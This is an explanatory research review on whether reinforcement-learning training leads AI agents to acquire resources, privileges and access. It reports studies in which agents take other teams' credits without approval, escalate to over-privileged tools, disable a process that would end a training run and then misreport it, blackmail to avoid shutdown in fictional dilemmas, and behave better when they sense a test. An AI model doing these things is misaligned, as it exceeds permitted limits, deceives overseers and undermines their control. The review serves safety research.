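In one budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 each scaled down their own team's services and were still 500 credits short. The policy required the finance department to approve transfers from other teams. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took just enough credits to cover the shortfall and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later.

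Other agents gave back what they had taken, as DeepSeek V4 Pro had done with a colleague's credential. In the deployment task, Gemini 3 Flash switched on the maintenance override, finished the deployment and switched the override off, which suggests it sought the extra permission only for the task.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled the process that was going to end a training run, then decided it had misread the rules and restored the schedule. It wrote in its final report that it had avoided bypassing these controls. False reports make a shortcut harder to catch, but they don't show why the agent took it.

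The researchers then repeated the three most affected tasks with the two Gemini models and the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles, a clearer statement of the policy, and an approved way to report being blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. When the models had the approved way to report, 14 runs ended in an accepted report, which suggests that many agents took shortcuts partly because they had no other way to finish.

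Models that suspect a test might behave better than usual. A search of the agents' visible text found 11 clear cases in which a model mentioned being tested, and in 10 of them it did not take the shortcut. These cases are too few to explain the low overall rate of taking the shortcut, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Hopman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 with different scenarios. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, that study tested for self-preservation, resource acquisition and protection of the model's goals, and found low rates of these behaviors in realistic settings. Short additions to the prompt encouraging the model to act more independently could change the results a great deal. The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because Hopman and colleagues counted only covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, while Instrumental Choices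 counts shortcuts whether or not the agent hides them.

### Offering more privilege than a task needs

The benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a useless-resource test for permissions. In each of its 544 scenarios, an agent chooses among six tools. Three are ordinary, and three do the same job with more power, for example by writing directly to a company's database instead of using the personnel system. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs the extra power.

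Agents rarely choose a more powerful tool than they need before anything goes wrong. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* The models' first choice was a powerful tool in 0.2% to 12.9% of scenarios, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The models therefore avoided extra privilege, perhaps because the descriptions of the powerful tools often mention that they bypass safeguards.

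Agents use powerful tools more often when ordinary tools fail. In the main version of the test, each ordinary tool returns a temporary error the first time the agent calls it and works the second time. In the 544 scenarios, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In Parkinson and colleagues' runs without failures, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6%. With failures, Qwen3-8B used one before trying every ordinary tool in 57% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 63%.

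Parkinson and colleagues call this premature escalation. The table shows how often all eight models did it and how often they used a powerful tool at any point. "Labels" means that each tool's description ended with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. "Instruction" means that the prompt instructed the agent to use the least privilege possible and to retry tools before escalating.

| Model | Premature: neither | Premature: labels | Premature: labels and instruction | Any use: neither | Any use: labels and instruction |
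|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 70.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

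The labels reduced premature escalation in every model, though Claude's change was too small to distinguish from chance. Irrelevant labels of the same length, which gave each tool's typical response time, did not have this effect. This is further evidence against an attraction to privilege, because an agent that wanted privilege could have used the labels to find the most powerful tool.

The labels often only delayed escalation. For example, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of premature escalation fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share of scenarios in which it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one rose by 15.1 points. Adding the instruction helped more, because it advised the agent to retry the same tool. The share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

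After a failure, the scenario no longer strictly tests whether an agent will take a resource it has no use for. The agent doesn't know that a second call would work, so switching to a tool that looks more robust can be a reasonable way to finish the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. It completed only 20% of the scenarios without the instruction.

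General safety training doesn't reliably stop escalation. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more often afterward, but their rate of premature escalation fell from 69% to 63% in one and rose from 50% to 61% in the other. Training aimed at escalation worked better. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 65% to 27% after imitation and GRPO with a reward that favored the ordinary tools.

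### What could still be hidden

These tests suggest that current agents seldom take resources they have no use for, and that they overreach mostly when trying to finish a blocked task. Shutdown experiments fit this pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Pro always stopped once its work was done. The main exceptions are ROME, which mined cryptocurrency though its tasks gave it no reason to, and the small model that picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

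A weak intrinsic preference would be easy to miss. Agents took a useless shortcut in one of 210 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. It could be higher still for some models, because each made only 21 of those runs. A preference too weak to make an agent run even one extra command wouldn't appear at all, but it could still matter when an agent makes thousands of small choices about how much memory to reserve or how many credentials to copy.

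The resources in these tests also mostly went to someone other than the agent. The credits went to the user's team, and overriding the maintenance controls let the agent finish a deployment. An agent that wanted money or compute for itself would have gained little. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the model's own position at stake by asking it to judge the same replacement decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor.

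A hidden long-term goal would be even harder to detect. An agent with such a goal would want resources only as a means to it, so it would ignore useless ones, as an ordinary agent does. It would behave differently only when a resource was useless for the task but useful for the hidden goal, such as an account that stays open after the task ends. The useless shortcuts in Instrumental Choices weren't designed to offer such resources.

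These tests also don't isolate what agentic reinforcement learning contributed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested finished models, in which safety training may have suppressed a resource-seeking tendency that earlier training had created. Alparslan tested checkpoints, but used written answers and a model trained mainly on other kinds of task. A developer could combine the two designs by running the permitted-but-useless condition on successive checkpoints of an agent, before any safety training. If the rate rose during training while the shortcut stayed useless, and rose most for the resources that helped in the most training tasks, that would be the first good evidence that agents come to pursue resources for their own sake because those resources are broadly useful.

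## How do longer tasks change which goals training reinforces?

Most published training episodes last a few dozen turns, and the estimates for each resource reflect that. In a longer task, an agent has more time to benefit from whatever it acquires early, but there is more time for something to go wrong. It is also harder to tell from the single score at the end which actions helped.

### How long the tasks are

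METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly.

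METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to about 400 within a year.

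The growth rate is better established than the horizon itself, since most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

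Models do far worse on everyday work than METR's chart implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to find the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal's summary, this was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly 9 and 6 hours, which is 33 and 41 times longer. METR's tasks have clear success criteria, which much office work lacks. Most training tasks also have clear criteria, so METR's figures may be the better guide to what a developer can train on.

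A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions. So a week of human work might take an agent a day or less.

Training episodes in published research are short by comparison. *VSearcher* (2026) limits each attempt to 30 tool calls and two and a half hours, *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) allows 30 turns per question, and *ToolAnchor* (2026) allows 100 turns. All three projects trained fairly small models, and the leading laboratories don't publish their limits. Episodes in actual use may not be much longer. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that most combinations of agent and task set averaged between 12 and 62 turns, though a few tasks ran far longer.

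The horizon still affects training, because a model trained with GRPO learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under GRPO, it would have learned only from the tasks with mixed results. As models improve, the tasks they can learn from get longer.

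### When it pays to acquire something first

If a resource takes *c* steps to get and saves *b* steps of work for every step that follows, then with *n* steps remaining,

net saving = *bn* − *c*

so acquiring it pays only if *n* is greater than *c*/*b*.

For example, an agent might spend 12 steps getting access to a fast test server that saves 0.2 steps for each remaining step of work. Getting access breaks even when 12/0.2 = 60 steps remain. With 30 steps left, the agent would lose a net 6 steps by getting access, and with 300 left it would save a net 48. If the attempt works only half the time, the break-even point doubles to 120 steps.

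Short tasks already reinforce opening a relevant file, which takes one step. They give less reason to set up better hardware, index a large repository or invest in stock, which all take effort before they help. A resource can also lose its value within a single task when too little time remains to use it, as capital does near the end of the year in Vending-Bench 2.

A mix of task lengths can reward an agent for acquiring too much. If 80% of tasks have 30 steps remaining and 20% have 300, the policies compare as follows:

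| Policy | Average steps saved per task |
|---|---|
| Never get access | 0 |
| Always get access | 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 48 = 4.8 |
| Get access only in long tasks | 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 |

The selective policy is best, but an agent has to learn it from the short tasks, and GRPO can reinforce it there only if losing 6 steps sometimes turns a success into a failure. If the short tasks have generous turn limits, an agent that always gets access scores as well as a selective one. A minority of long tasks could then establish a habit of always getting access that training on the short tasks never corrects. But generous limits on the long tasks can prevent this habit from forming, because saving steps doesn't increase the reward if the agent would have finished in time anyway.

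### Interruptions add up

If an agent faces a 1% chance of interruption each hour, its chance of at least one interruption in *t* hours is 1 − 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>. The table compares this with the chance when a precaution halves the hourly risk.

| Hours the agent runs | Chance of interruption | With the risk halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |

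If any interruption ruins the task, the precaution raises the chance of success by half a percentage point in a one-hour task and by 24 points in a hundred-hour task. If it also lowered that chance by one point because of lost time, training would reinforce it only on the longer task.

An agent that saves its work every hour and can count on a restart should expect one interruption in 100 hours, losing about half an hour of work on average. As in shorter tasks, it gains more from saving its work than from protecting its process. If training excludes attempts that end in a machine failure, as SWE-Master's does, it doesn't reinforce either precaution against such failures.

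An agent also needs to keep its access for longer in a longer task. If a login expires after 12 hours, an agent doesn't need to renew it in a one-hour task but must renew it three times in a 40-hour one. An agent that learned to renew its login might keep renewing it after its work was done, and an observer could easily and wrongly conclude that it wanted access for its own sake.

### Work that outgrows the context window

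At 1,500 tokens per turn, a 3,000-turn task produces 4.5 million tokens, enough to fill a 128,000-token window about 35 times. The agent then needs some record of its earlier work. The quality of its notes also matters more, because if each transfer to a new window had a 2% chance of losing a crucial fact, the agent would lose at least one in about half of such tasks.

Length alone doesn't determine how much memory a task needs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, points out that the number of steps in a task, the size of a model's context window and a system's ability to store information can vary independently. For instance, an agent would take many steps to solve a thousand separate one-hour math problems but would need little memory of the earlier ones. METR doesn't count such a series as a thousand-hour task, because many people or AI calls could easily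 do the problems in parallel.

### One score for thousands of actions

According to *Self-Credit* (2026), a whole attempt at a long task usually receives a single reward of 0 or 1, however many turns it took. The version of GRPO that K2-Horizon uses weights every attempt equally regardless of length, so an advantage of +1.73 spread over 20 actions of equal length gives each action about 0.09, while the same advantage spread over 3,000 gives each about 0.0006.

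Noise is a more serious problem than the small size of each update. If half the attempts include an action that raises the chance of success by *d*, and about half of all attempts succeed, it takes roughly 4/*d*<sup>2</sup> attempts before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error. That is 100 attempts for an action that adds 20 percentage points, but 10,000 for one that adds 2. Longer tasks contain more actions with small effects, and a developer can run fewer attempts at each task.

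Long tasks with a single score should favor resources that decide the outcome and habits that recur, over resources that help slightly and only once. A task that is impossible without a login remains impossible at any length, so attempts that log in still stand out. An agent may also repeat a general habit, such as checking a file before editing it, hundreds of times in one episode, and the combined effect can be large even if each check adds little.

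Longer tasks should also do less to discourage agents from acquiring resources they don't need. Copying an unneeded password takes one step, which is 5% of a 20-step budget but only 0.03% of a 3,000-step one. In the longer task, the effect on success is far too small to influence training, so a tendency to pick up useless resources could persist because nothing removes it.

### What planning further ahead does to POWER

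In the theory of Turner, Smith and colleagues, an agent with discount rate *γ* looks about 1/(1 − *γ*) steps ahead, which is 10 steps when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Their result that a state offering a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as that state holds at any discount rate, but their result about avoiding shutdown to reach more long-run outcomes applies to agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future.

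A small example shows why the discount rate matters. Rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent can settle immediately in one state, with an average reward of 1/2 per step, or spend one step earning nothing to reach a place where it can choose the better of two states, with an average of 2/3. The detour is worth more on average if

*γ* × 2/3 > 1/2

or *γ* > 0.75, which corresponds to looking about four steps ahead. This is the payback threshold in another form.

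Edouard Harris and Simon Suo measured how POWER changes with the planning horizon on small grids, where an agent moves one cell at a time. They gave each cell a random reward, computed the best possible behavior, and averaged over many sets of rewards. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, because each junction offered similar immediate choices. A far-sighted agent had the most POWER at a few junctions near the center. From these, it could reach any cell in at most 7 steps, while from a junction near the edge the farthest cell was at least 10 steps away.

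Raising the discount rate from 0.01 to 0.99 concentrated POWER in fewer, more central cells, and the same pattern appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells. Harris notes that this concentration is relative, since POWER rises in every cell as an agent looks further ahead. In experiments with two agents, Harris found that forbidding them to occupy the same cell made the instrumental interests of short-sighted agents more compatible and those of far-sighted agents less compatible.

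An administrator's account or a well-equipped server could be like a central cell, because many tasks pass through it. If so, longer tasks would concentrate instrumental value in fewer resources. But in these grids the goal was equally likely to be anywhere and agents behaved perfectly, and neither is true of a language model trained on bug reports. The pattern is a reason to look for this concentration in training environments, where nobody has measured it yet.

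Ordinary GRPO has no direct counterpart to the discount rate. It gives the first action in an episode the same advantage as the last, so the episode's length sets the horizon. Some methods, including CompactionRL, bring a discount back. CompactionRL gives less credit to text written long before the end of the episode, so it should reinforce early actions whose benefits come later less strongly.

### Methods for training on long tasks

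Many developers still use one score for a long episode, even when they divide it into parts. *ECHO* (2026) splits an attempt into segments that each fit in the context window but gives every segment the same advantage. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* does the same and gives no separate reward for summaries or for searches of past records. Training can then reinforce good notes, but only as strongly as everything else in the attempt.

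Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, give each segment its own credit. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent works until software compacts its context. The software saves the context and the state of the environment at that point.
2. A second model, called a critic, predicts how likely the agent is to succeed from there.
3. The software restarts the agent from selected saved points and sees how these continuations turn out, favoring points where the results should improve the critic's predictions most.
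4. It combines the critic's prediction with the average result of the continuations, giving the prediction the weight of one continuation.
5. Each segment's advantage is the estimated chance of success after it minus the chance before it. This applies to everything the agent wrote in that segment, including its own summary.

If the critic predicts 0.5 for a saved point and three continuations average 0.9, the combined estimate is (0.5 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.8. If the estimate before the segment was 0.3, the segment gets an advantage of +0.5 even if the agent later makes a mistake and fails.

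Jiang and colleagues compared this with GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter model, using the same generation budget for each training step.

| Benchmark | GRPO | FOCUS | Difference (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching a fixed collection) | 48.2% | 55.4% | +7.2 (2.4 to 12.1) |
| DeonticBench (applying laws and rules to cases) | 52.4% | 56.5% | +4.1 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| LocBench (finding the files to change, first guess) | 70.1% | 72.4% | +2.3 (−1.2 to 8.1) |

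On a model three times larger, the gain on DeonticBench was only 2 points and could have been due to chance.

Credit of this kind should make seeking all types of useful resources more rewarding, because an agent that finds a needed password gets credit as soon as its prospects improve. It should also reduce accidental credit for useless resources, which leave the chance of success unchanged. But if passwords usually help, the critic may overestimate an agent's prospects whenever it holds one, and training would then reinforce copying passwords on tasks where they are useless. This resembles the confusion of reward with value that Marklund and colleagues analyzed, but is less severe. An overestimate of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the credit for the segment where the agent copied the password and subtracts 0.2 from the credit for the next segment, so the agent can't keep earning credit by holding on to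 the password. Three accurate continuations would also reduce the error to 0.05.

A method called GEPO gives a more direct incentive. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GEPO builds a graph for each task and adjusts rewards according to how central a state is in it. The states with the most POWER in Harris and Suo's mazes were central in much the same sense. If many routes to success passed through a login or a shared server, GEPO might reward the agent for reaching it, even in an attempt that didn't need it. Because GEPO measures centrality separately for each task, it wouldn't necessarily reward the same resource in every task.

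Credit for individual steps can also be unreliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep* that what happens after a step also depends on later actions and chance. When later events explain most of the variation, their method reduces the step's own credit and relies more on the score for the whole attempt. That probably weakens the step credit for actions whose benefits come much later, such as buying stock, more than the step credit for reading a useful file. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes step credit and whole-attempt credit according to how unlikely the model's own response was. Routine actions may then get little credit of their own, which would make unnecessary habits harder to remove.

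Raising the step limit in stages, as *Thinking vs. Doing* did with web agents, changes which preparations are worth the steps they take. Getting the test server is worthwhile only when the limit is above 60 steps, so training discourages it while the limit is 30. By the time the limit passes 60, the agent may have stopped trying to get the server, and GRPO can't reinforce an action that doesn't appear in any attempt.

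When training restarts an agent from a saved point and compares the continuations, each one begins with the resources the agent had already acquired. The comparison therefore reinforces using those resources well, but not acquiring them. Because the agent resumes from a summary and a restored environment, this training also favors writing good notes over self-protection.

### Will long tasks make up much of training?

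Long tasks may remain rare in training because they take a lot of compute to run and are slow to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the point that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. If each step takes the same compute, one attempt of 3,000 steps uses as much as a hundred attempts of 30 steps but yields only one score instead of a hundred.

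How much a few long tasks affect training depends on how the training method averages over attempts and tokens. If 5% of attempts last 3,000 steps and the rest last 30, the long attempts contain 84% of all steps. K2-Horizon's method averages over each attempt separately, which would give the long attempts only 5% of the weight. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* averages over all tokens together, which would give them about 84%. A developer who averages over all tokens could therefore train mostly on long-task behavior while running few long tasks.

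Developers may not need to train on long tasks if skills carry over from short ones. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents on attempts of at most 100 turns, and they could then work for more than 200. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained a small agent to reason over long texts, which raised its scores by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 points on BrowseComp, two sets of web research tasks. Both results suggest that a model can handle long tasks without being rewarded for long-term investments. But they only measure skill, and don't show whether other learned behavior also carries over. An agent that had learned from short tasks to copy every password it saw would have many more opportunities to do so in a task ten times longer.

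The third reason for doubt is that developers can supply what long tasks require. They can summarize the context automatically, renew logins, restart failed machines and reserve enough hardware at the start. They already do much of this, because failed episodes waste expensive compute. A longer task would then make these resources more useful without making an agent seek them. This argument is convincing for hardware and continued operation, which developers have good reason to control. It is weaker for information, because finding things out is often the task itself. It is also weaker for notes, because software can trigger a summary but the agent still has to judge what will matter a thousand steps later.

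## Can varied training keep these goals instrumental?

Long tasks do little to stop an agent from collecting things it doesn't need, but a developer could discourage this by varying what a resource does. Suppose a resource helps in some training tasks, makes no difference in others and lowers the score in the rest. An agent that always seeks it should score worse than one that first checks whether it helps. Training would keep reinforcing that check, so the agent would be more likely to keep treating the resource as a means to completing the task.

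The evidence that this works comes mostly from small networks trained on video games.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agents still ran skillfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

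The agents still got some of the moved coins by running into them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. That small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20% of levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin, and moving it in more levels increased the effect. The variation doesn't have to include every position. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

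More variation was needed in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner. They then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though this often led it to the wrong place.

Their most relevant game is Keys and Chests, because it includes a resource. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed the reward. This could be a habit rather than a desire for keys, but either way the agents had learned to seek a resource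 and kept seeking it after they had enough.

### A design for spare compute

No published experiment seems to have varied a resource's usefulness in this way and then tested whether a language-model agent still sought it for its own sake.

Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success with one GPU and can reserve a second. In some tasks, the second GPU speeds up the agent's experiments and raises its chance of success to 0.8. In others, a slow disk is holding up the work, so the second GPU makes no difference. In the rest, a job that needs two GPUs waits so long in the queue that the chance of success falls to 0.3. The agent can find out which kind of task it has by running a short trial, but the lost time lowers its chance of success by 0.01.

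The table compares three policies under two mixes of these tasks. In the first mix, the GPU helps in 90% of tasks, makes no difference in 8% and does harm in 2%. In the second, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Policy | Success when the GPU usually helps | Success in the varied mix |
|---|---|---|
| Never reserve the GPU | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Always reserve it | 76.6% | 56.0% |
| Check, then reserve it only if it helps | 76.0% | 61.0% |

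In the first mix, checking isn't worth the time. In the second, it adds 5 percentage points. If the GPU does harm in a share *c* of tasks, then

advantage of checking = 0.2*c* − 0.01

and the difference vanishes when *c* is 5%. Below that share, training favors always reserving the GPU. The threshold depends on how hard it is to check, so if the trial lowered the chance of success by 0.05, the GPU would have to do harm in 25% of tasks.

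The formula doesn't include the share of tasks where the GPU is merely useless, so adding more of these tasks can't teach restraint unless taking the GPU has some disadvantage, such as using up a turn the agent needs for something else. These tasks are still useful for testing an agent after training.

Chance can also hide a small advantage. Detecting a difference of *d* takes about 4/*d*<sup>2</sup> attempts, so the 5-point advantage in the varied mix would take roughly 1,600 attempts to detect. If the GPU did harm in only 10% of tasks, the advantage would be 1 point and would take about 40,000 attempts. The small share of moved coins in CoinRun may have been enough because an agent that ran past the coin lost the entire reward, while looking for it took little effort.

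### Choosing tasks by regret

Instead of fixing the mix in advance, a developer can look for the tasks on which an agent's present policy does worst compared with what is possible. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this approach. An agent's regret on a task is

regret = best achievable expected score − the agent's expected score

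Ordinary training maximizes the average score, while minimax-regret training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret. In the GPU example, an agent that always reserves the GPU has a regret of 0.2 on tasks where the GPU does harm, and one that never reserves it has a regret of 0.3 on tasks where it helps. An agent that checks has a regret of 0.01 on every task, so it is the best of the three by this standard, however rare the harmful tasks are.

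Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about the difference. They consider a substitute goal that leads to the right behavior in most training tasks but the wrong behavior in a share *α* of them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average is within *ε* of the best possible. If *α* is no greater than *ε*, training can produce an agent that pursues the substitute goal everywhere, because failing completely on those tasks would lower its average by at most *ε*. Minimax-regret training to the same tolerance rules this out. It produces an agent that scores within *ε* of the best possible on any mix of the available tasks, as long as the agent can tell which task it faces. The guarantee is slightly weaker if the agent has to spend time finding out, as in the GPU example.

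The researchers tested this in three maze games. Training on mazes drawn at random from a fixed mix produced the wrong goal in two of the games, including a version of Keys and Chests, until about 10% of the mazes separated the right goal from the substitute. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods kept a library of mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1% of the mazes separated the two goals. The most advanced method, which could edit mazes and was given the best achievable score for each, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such mazes tested, down to one in 100,000.

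That method used information that developers usually lack. When it had to estimate the best achievable score from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The same could happen with a language-model agent that always reserves extra hardware. If no attempt shows that the task is easier without the extra hardware, the estimated regret will be close to zero.

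The approach also requires a way to generate the unusual tasks and a correct reward for each. A developer who builds a GPU task can at least decide, before the agent attempts it, whether the GPU should help.

### An example with language models

One language-model experiment used a similar mix, but with accusations instead of resources. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. The auditor should report a problem only when there is one. Under the first two reward schemes, it learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

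Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and mixed in models with nothing to find. They concluded that these harmless cases were necessary to keep false accusations rare. In the best run, where this calibration training made up half of each batch, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its audit quality rose to 72.7, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0, so learning to avoid false accusations didn't prevent it from learning to find real problems. But the experiment concerns a skill, and doesn't show whether an auditor that makes fewer accusations has different motives.

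Training Qwen3-8B to favor ordinary tools over more powerful ones was a closer test of resource seeking. But the powerful tools were never necessary, so the model could have learned to avoid them without learning to judge when a task required them.

### Does the training change motives more broadly?

A developer who varies how useful GPUs are during training would want the agent to learn restraint with credentials and money too. Research on other kinds of misbehavior gives mixed evidence on how well such training generalizes.

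In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 responses that avoided misconduct in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehavior on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the model's values and ethics, and to about 1% with more of this data.

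However, training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. An agent could likewise learn to leave spare GPUs alone while still copying every password it finds.

In another dataset, a user faced an ethical problem and Claude gave advice, so the model never had to act in a dilemma of its own. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of the test-like cases, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior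 rate was 19%.

This suggests that a developer should combine varied tasks with explanations of why an agent should take only the resources its work requires. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Explanations may also be too weak to counteract thousands of tasks that always reward taking more.

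Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about such methods. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for training on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The effects of the documents about bad behavior tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length, and neither set of documents made much difference in realistic chats and agentic tasks.

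Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. That training targeted harmless behavior, which may have helped preserve the benefits, and they might not survive training on ordinary coding or office tasks.

Other results are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long conversations, and in larger models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, used GPT-OSS-20B to replicate an OpenAI finding that reinforcing traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behavior more widely. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps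 because their data wasn't good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

None of these studies measured whether an agent takes resources it doesn't need. They make it plausible that varied training could produce a general habit of restraint, but a developer would have to test for that habit with resources and tasks absent from training.

### What can go wrong

An agent may learn to recognize each kind of task without learning to check whether the resource helps. If the prompt mentions a quota only when extra compute does harm, the agent can learn to decline the compute whenever it sees that word. To prevent this, a developer could use the same wording in all three kinds of task and make the right choice depend on something the agent has to investigate, such as whether the processor or the disk is slowing the program down. Even then, the agent might learn to take the GPU whenever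 one particular log message appears. Testing it with new programs would help reveal this.

A more general version of the problem is that a model can recognize when it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially had a misbehavior rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at noticing evaluations. When researchers partly suppressed its internal signal for this, the rate rose to about 8%. A commenter on *broadening the training set for alignment* worries that training on a wider range of test-like situations may have caused the increased awareness. Varied resource tasks could have the same effect if they look artificial.

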